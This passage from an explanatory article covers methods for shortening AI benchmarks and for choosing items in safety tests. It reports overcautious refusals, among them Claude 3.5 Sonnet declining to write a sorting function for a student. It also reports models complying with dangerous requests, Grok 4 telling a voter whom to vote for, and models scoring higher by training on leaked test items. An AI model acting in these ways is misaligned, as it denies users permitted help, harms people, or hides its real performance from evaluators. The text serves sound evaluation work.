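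| Random items, AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Regression did best when the new models resembled the panel, but was among the worst methods when they were stronger. Running four times as many items barely reduced its error, because it still relied on a relationship learned from weaker models. A tester who checked the methods only on a random division of the models would have picked regression, one of the least suitable methods for judging stronger models.

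Only AIPW, short for *augmented inverse propensity weighting*, beat the plain average for stronger models, on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It draws n of the N items at random and runs the new model on them. A regression then learns to predict the new model's result on an item from the panel's results on that item. The estimate is

average result on the drawn items + (N − n)/N × (average prediction for the other items − average prediction for the drawn items).

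Suppose a tester draws 20 of 100 items and the new model passes 80% of them. The regression predicts an average of 75% on those 20 and 70% on the other 80. The drawn items appear slightly easier than the rest, so the estimate is 80% + 0.8 × (70% − 75%) = 76%. If the regression's predictions are too low by the same amount on every item, the error cancels in the subtraction. If it predicts the same result for every item, the adjustment is zero and the estimate is the plain average. This protection against regression errors, like that of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, depends on drawing the items at random.

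The gain was modest and shrank from 12.6% with 50 items to 2.3% with 200. Zhang and colleagues also state that random sampling with twice as many items beats every other method, even for similar models. Their average errors don't support this for similar models, where 100 random items gave an error of 3.3 points and 50 items with ridge regression gave 2.9. The claim holds for stronger models, where 100 random items gave an error of 3.1 points and 50 items with AIPW gave 4.0.

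A model's strength is one source of error, but almost all the methods also made larger errors on models whose pattern of passes and failures differed from the panel's. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 images had a lower average error than random sampling with 100, but it did worse on the models least like the panel.

### Choosing among random sets

If a plain average over random items is so hard to beat, a builder can try to avoid the occasional bad draw. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, explain where bad draws come from. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same items, so a set that happens to be easy raises every model's score at once. They call this error the *common shift*. For k items from a benchmark of N, its standard deviation is approximately

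s = √((N − k)/(k(N − 1))) × σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M),

where σ is the standard deviation of one model's scores across items, ρ is the average correlation between two models' results and M is the number of models. Adding models shrinks only the (1 − ρ)/M part, so the shift never averages out when ρ is above zero.

Suppose a builder draws 100 items from a benchmark of 1,000, each of 100 models passes half the benchmark, and ρ is 0.3. The common shift has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Under the theory, the most common average error is about 3.4 points, but about one set in 20 has an average error above 5.5. If the models' results were unrelated, the standard deviation of the shift would be about 0.5 points. An equal shift for every model changes their scores but not their order, so it matters more for estimating scores on the full benchmark than for ranking models.

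Ling and colleagues' method, BestRand, uses a few inexpensive runs to avoid draws that are too easy or too hard. With its default settings, a builder who wants 100 items does the following:

1. Draw a pool of 400 items at random and run five existing models on it as probes.
2. Draw 128 random sets of 100 items from the pool.
3. Keep the set on which the five probes' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool.
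4. Run each new model on that set and report its plain average.

The probes can remove only the part of the shift that they predict. If the probe results explain 75% of the shift's variance, even a perfect match on them leaves half of the shift's standard deviation.

Ling and colleagues tested BestRand on 70 benchmarks, keeping between 2% and 50% of the items. Its average error was 2.92 points on text benchmarks and 5.43 on agent benchmarks, compared with 3.47 and 6.14 for random sampling. These tests favoured simple methods because only five earlier models were available for choosing the items. With hundreds or thousands of models, BestRand did about as well as the best alternatives.

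They also tested three changes in the population of models. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

| Method | Weaker to stronger models | New model families | Older to newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2.02 | 1.97 | 2.01 |
| BestRand | 1.74 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| ZipBench | 2.43 | 2.16 | 2.15 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 2.46 | 2.20 | 2.27 |
| Anchor points | 5.63 | 7.26 | 8.23 |

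Averaged over the three kinds of change, BestRand's error was 13% lower than that of random sampling. The paper's headline figure of 21.8% is relative to a group of methods that includes weaker ones. ZipBench, which picks representatives from clusters of items, was slightly better than random sampling in the main tests but worse after every change. BestRand probably keeps its advantage because it uses old models only to choose between random sets. If the old models are a poor guide to the new one, the builder loses the improvement but still has something close to an ordinary random sample.

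### DISCO's result on newer models

DISCO seems to contradict these findings. It relies heavily on a predictor trained on old models, yet its rank correlation on newer models was 0.987 in the main test, no lower than the 0.986 that Rubinstein and colleagues found when they divided the models randomly. They argue that dividing models by date reflects real use and that dividing them by score is an artificial stress test.

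The objection has some merit. Zhang and colleagues left out the models between the weakest half and the strongest 30%, so every new model was much stronger than those in the panel. Developers usually have results from models closer to the one they are testing. DISCO also had a large panel, and so had far more to learn from than the methods in the BestRand tests.

But a later model isn't necessarily stronger or different. Public leaderboards contain many new versions of older models, and a predictor can be accurate on those without being accurate on a real advance. DISCO's random forest also can't predict a score above the best panel model's, because it averages the panel models' full scores. If the best panel model scored 70%, the forest could not predict the true 86% of the new model in the example. One such error at the top would barely change a rank correlation across about 40 models of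 very different ability. Rubinstein and colleagues themselves name changes in the model population, such as new architectures or training methods, as DISCO's main limitation.

Work on predicting whole-benchmark scores also suggests that newer models are often predictable. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and used a model's known scores to predict the missing ones. For 27 newly released models, they used only data from before each release, plus five of the model's own scores. The median error was 4.83 points, close to the 4.6 points for scores hidden from the full table. An error this size is too large to separate models with similar scores.

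The date test supports using DISCO for routine comparisons among models similar to those in its panel, but it doesn't justify trusting DISCO's score for a model that may be the best yet. A tester should run the full benchmark on such a model, or a random sample large enough to detect the expected lead.

### When to refresh the set

A fixed schedule is less useful than watching for signs that new models have moved away from the panel. Several are cheap to monitor:

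- New models pass nearly all the chosen items, or their scores bunch together. Recalculating each item's variance with only recent models shows which items have stopped separating them.
- A model passes items that the whole panel failed. In the 100-item example, running just five of the 20 hard items would have a 98% chance of including at least one that the new model passes.
- Predicted scores reach the top of the panel's range, where a regression has little to learn from and a random forest can go no higher.
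- Estimates for recent models are consistently too low or too high when the tester runs a fresh random sample or the full benchmark.
- A new model's results agree with the panel's less than they used to.

The last sign needs an adjustment for accuracy, because two accurate models often agree even if their errors are unrelated. Zhang and colleagues subtract the agreement expected by chance, then divide by the largest value that difference could have. If two models each pass 80% of the items, they would agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The tester should calculate this on randomly chosen items, since items chosen because models disagree on them would distort the result.

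A rising score can also mean that the chosen items have leaked into training data. If a model improves much more on the published short set than on comparable unreleased items, the set needs replacing even if it still separates models well.

Refreshing means running some recent models on the full benchmark, adding them to the panel and choosing again. In the example, the ten hard items that the new model passed become contested, which makes 50 contested items and leaves ten that no model passes. The correction becomes 0.40 + 0.50 × contested score. The new model passes 46 of the 50 contested items, so its estimated full score is 86%, which is correct. Model A passes 30 of them, and its estimate stays at 70%. But its score on the contested items drops from 75% to 60% although the model hasn't changed, so raw scores from the old and new sets should not be plotted together. The builder can run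 several models on both sets to check that each model's two estimated full scores agree.

Once a builder has used the held-out models' results to improve the selection, those models are part of the panel, and their scores are no longer evidence of how the set will work on models that weren't used to build it. The new set then needs to be checked on other models.

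## Choosing items for safety and behaviour tests

A safety test often has to show whether a model meets a standard, such as refusing every request on a list, rather than how it ranks against other models. Choosing items by how much models' scores differ can remove items that are essential to that standard.

### Twenty dangerous requests

Suppose a test contains 20 dangerous requests. All ten panel models refuse 15 of them and differ on the other five, so a builder who selects by variance keeps only those five. A new model then refuses all five but complies with three of the 15 dropped requests.

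| | Contested requests refused | Other requests refused | Score on the short test | Score on the full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P, in the panel | 3 of 5 | 15 of 15 | 60% | 90% |
| New model | 5 of 5 | 12 of 15 | 100% | 85% |

The new model gets a perfect score on the short test, although it complies with more dangerous requests than Model P does. Converting this to a full score with the fixed correction, 0.75 + 0.25 × contested score, still gives 100%, because the formula counts the other 15 requests as refused by every model. Adding a random six of those 15 to the short test would still miss all three failures 18% of the time.

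Refusals from all ten models on a panel are also limited evidence that new models will refuse. Even if the new models came from the same population as the panel, the result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 26% of them complying.

A model may also comply with a request only occasionally. If it complies in 10% of attempts, a tester needs 29 runs of that request to have a 95% chance of seeing it comply at least once. If the tester runs each of the 15 requests 20 times and the model refuses all 300 times, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its average compliance rate is below about 1%. For any single request, though, 20 refusals rule out only rates above 14%. The standard has to state whether its limit applies to the average or to each request.

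Published methods for shortening safety benchmarks are mostly designed to preserve scores and rankings. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) discarded items with a variance of 0.01 or less from six benchmarks. Their panels had at most 82 models, so this removed only items on which every model got the same result. With 99 or more models, the same cutoff would also remove an item that exactly one model fails.

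One of the six, AIR-Bench 2024, has 5,694 items covering 314 categories of risk. Six items chosen to suit each model gave new models much the same ranking as the full benchmark, with an average correlation of 0.91. Six items may be enough to rank models, but they are too few to show that a model behaves safely across all 314 categories.

### The argument over criterion-referenced tests

Educational researchers had a similar argument decades ago. In 1969, James Popham and T. R. Husek distinguished *norm-referenced* tests, which compare people with each other, from *criterion-referenced* tests, which compare each person with a fixed standard. In one of their examples, a dog owner who needs to know how high to build a fence tests how high the dog can jump. The owner doesn't need to know how the dog compares with other dogs.

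Popham and Husek concluded that a criterion-referenced test doesn't need a spread of scores. An item belongs in the test if it represents the standard, even if everyone passes it. They still thought it worth checking any item that weaker students pass more often than stronger ones. They also warned against judging such tests by the usual reliability measures. For example, Cronbach's alpha is undefined if every student gets full marks, because the total scores have no variance.

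Woodson, in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, called this position an error because it judges items by statistics from one sample. Scores on an item may not vary within one class but vary a lot across a wider range of students. Woodson also argued, in *Classical Test Theory and Criterion-Referenced Scales*, that an item's difficulty and discrimination depend heavily on who took the test during calibration.

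A dangerous request that all current models refuse belongs in the test despite its zero variance, for the reason Popham and Husek gave. But its results should vary in a wider group that includes a model without safety training. If that model also passes, perhaps because the request is too garbled to answer, the item doesn't test refusal.

Calling a test norm-referenced or criterion-referenced did not settle how to choose its items. *Criterion-Referenced Tests* (1972) noted that definitions differed enough for the same test to count as norm-referenced under one and criterion-referenced under another. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, found that people gave several different answers to some of the questions Popham and Husek had raised. A benchmark builder does better to decide what each score is for, since the same items can be used to check models against a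 standard when results are reported item by item, and to rank models when results are added up.

### Spread and pupils' backgrounds

In *A Game Without Winners* (2004), an article for the education association ASCD, Popham later made the stronger claim that selecting items for spread favours those that reflect what pupils bring to school over those that reflect what they learn there. Makers of school tests need a wide range of scores from an hour or two of testing, so most of their items end up with pass rates between 40% and 60%. Family income also varies widely, he argued, so items that depend on it reliably spread the scores.

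Popham gives the example of a question that asks 11- and 12-year-olds which tool would show whether a distant planet has mountains or rivers. A child whose family owns a telescope has an advantage that doesn't come from lessons. Popham went through one grade's items in two national tests and judged that 40% to 80% of the items in reading, language arts, science and social studies were linked to family background, compared with 15% to 20% in mathematics. Such items have low *instructional sensitivity*, which Ing describes as the degree to which an item reflects knowledge that results from teaching.

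The evidence for the claim is limited, because the counts are one expert's judgement of the questions, without data on how pupils answered them. Popham also found the same fault in tests built around state standards, which he blamed largely on curricula too broad to teach, so selecting for spread can't be the only cause. Using mathematics results from 58 countries, Muskens, Frankenhuis and Borghans (2024) found in *Math items about real-world content lower test-scores of students* that some real-world content lowers the scores of pupils from poorer families. This supports the idea that an item's content can favour some backgrounds, but not the claim that selecting for spread picks out such items.

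### Safety scores that track capability

In AI testing, general capability can have the same effect as family background. It varies widely between models and affects many items that are supposed to measure something else. Checking discrimination may not screen out these items. *Item discrimination*, a paper subtitled "when more is worse", explains that an item can discriminate strongly because it also depends on a second, unwanted trait that tends to occur with the intended one. A builder who keeps the most discriminating items will then favour those that depend on both traits.

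Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured this overlap for 26 chat models. They combined each model's capability benchmark results into one score, weighting the benchmarks to spread the models' scores as widely as possible, and correlated that score with results on each safety benchmark. About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. In the examples below, a higher benchmark score means safer behaviour.

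| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite manipulative prompts | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

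If a builder pools these benchmarks and most items come from the first two, a discrimination check against the total score will tend to reject the items on jailbreaks and sycophancy.

Newer studies find the same problem in some kinds of safety test but not in others. Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same concept, although the correlations with capability were negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported bias test, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may get this wrong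 because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

Tests of whether models refuse dangerous requests, and of *over-refusal* (refusing harmless ones), were exceptions in that study. They measured something distinct from capability, and models that did well on one type of test tended to do badly on the other. *PropensityBench* (2025) also found only a weak correlation between models' general ability and their tendency towards unsafe actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the most capable models in that test and also one of the most prone to unsafe actions.

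How closely a safety test appears to track capability can depend on the metric. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, in which a model decides whether recorded runs of AI agents were safe. Across 20 models, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe runs correlated with MMLU at 0.71, while the share of safe runs that a model recognised as safe correlated at only 0.16. The second correlation was 0.85 for the first nine models, so an estimate based on a small set of models can be badly wrong.

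A model can also look safe because it lacks ability. Wang and colleagues point out that AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, scores how much of each task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails scores as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, but the score alone can't show whether it refused the tasks or couldn't do them.

A single safety score can be misleading even when capability doesn't affect it. Suppose a test has 80 dangerous requests and 20 harmless ones that look dangerous. A strict model that refuses everything scores 80%. A more lenient model that refuses 50 of the dangerous requests and answers all the harmless ones scores 70%. If the models in the panel differ only in how strict they are, the higher-scoring models fail the harmless requests, so those 20 items have negative discrimination. Deleting them would let a model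 that refuses everything score 100%.

Models that do well on some safety benchmarks tend to do worse on others. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless ones. A single safety ability explained only 47% of the variation between models. Three abilities, which the researchers call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

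Separate short tests for each ability also worked better than a single pooled test. With 25 items chosen for truthfulness, the correlation with models' full TruthfulQA ranking was 0.73. It fell to 0.60 when the same number of items had to cover all eight benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that a short test that reproduces the full benchmark may still fail to predict safety in real use.

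Ren and colleagues wanted tests that show progress on safety separately from general progress. Correlation with capability is a serious fault in such a test, but it matters less when the test checks whether a model meets a standard. For example, if a model must not repeat a dangerous medical myth, it can meet that standard through either better training or greater knowledge.

### Disagreement as a search tool

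Disagreement between models is more useful for finding situations in which the right behaviour is unclear. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used it to look for problems in *model specs*, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. The method had four steps:

1. Draw random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and have AI models write requests that bring the two values into conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that a move to cloud computing will halve costs, with no caveats.
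2. Collect answers from 12 models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI.
3. Score each answer on both values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it).
4. Calculate the standard deviation of the 12 scores for each value, and take the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement.

This produced more than 300,000 varied scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially on over 70,000 of them. Three AI judges then checked the five OpenAI models' answers against the April 2025 version of OpenAI's published spec. In the table, an answer counts as a failure if most of the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

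| Scenarios | At least one of the five models fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When models answer differently, it is no surprise that at least one breaks a rule. The last column is better evidence of a problem in the rules themselves, because if five different answers all fail, perhaps no answer can satisfy the spec. All five failed in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement, compared with 0.7% of those with the least. In some of these cases, one principle called for assuming good intentions while another called for avoiding possible harm.

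The judges are a weak point because any two of them agreed on only about 70% of answers, and one, o3, was also among the models being tested. Humans therefore need to check the flagged scenarios. Even at the highest levels of disagreement, about 90% of scenarios had at least one passing answer.

Searching for disagreement between models also misses failures that they all share. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a breach of the spec's principle that models should present any point of view. Readers may disagree about whether the models or the spec should change.

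Selecting items by standard deviation can also miss a single unusual model. If 11 models score 1 on a value and the twelfth scores 5, the standard deviation is only 1.1, below the study's threshold of 1.5. The study searched separately for such outliers and found the most from Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one of its outlier responses, Grok 4 told an undecided voter whom to vote for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's outliers tended to be overcautious, such as declining to write a simple sorting function for a student. The study also found consistent differences between developers' models. For example, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, while OpenAI models more often expressed efficiency.

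Later work searches for differences between two models at a time. Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia (2026), in *PromptSplit*, represent each prompt and its output together as a set of numbers, then find the directions in which the two models' results differ most, which identifies the types of prompt that the models respond to differently. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) starts from 1,000 prompts taken from real conversations and not chosen to provoke differences. In one of the methods it compares, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and similar differences are then grouped into a general hypothesis about how the two models behave. Purpose-built dilemmas can reveal rarer differences than ordinary prompts, which show the ones users are likely to meet.

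### Recommendation: a must-pass set and a contested set

The following rule is a recommendation based on this evidence. None of the studies above tested the whole procedure.

1. **Start from the standard.** Write down what a model must do, then choose must-pass items that represent each requirement. Keep them whatever their variance, and remove one only if it is faulty or the standard changes.
2. **Check that the items can fail.** Run them on a model without safety training, and pair dangerous requests with harmless ones that look similar, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything.
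3. **Run every must-pass item on every new model, several times.** Set the permitted failure rate in advance and report each failure separately. A high score elsewhere should not make up for one.
4. **Choose contested items by disagreement, separately for each behaviour.** Read them before using them. If the models disagree because a rule is unclear, settle the rule before scoring anyone on it. An item can belong to both sets: if the standard requires refusing all 20 requests in the earlier example, the five contested ones are must-pass items that also help to rank models.
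5. **Refresh the contested set as new models arrive.** When every model passes a contested item, keep it as a must-pass item if the standard requires it, and otherwise retire it from the ranking.
6. **Keep the requirements fixed, but vary the wording.** Developers may train on published items, so write new private versions of the must-pass requests. A model that passes the published versions and fails the new ones has not met the standard.
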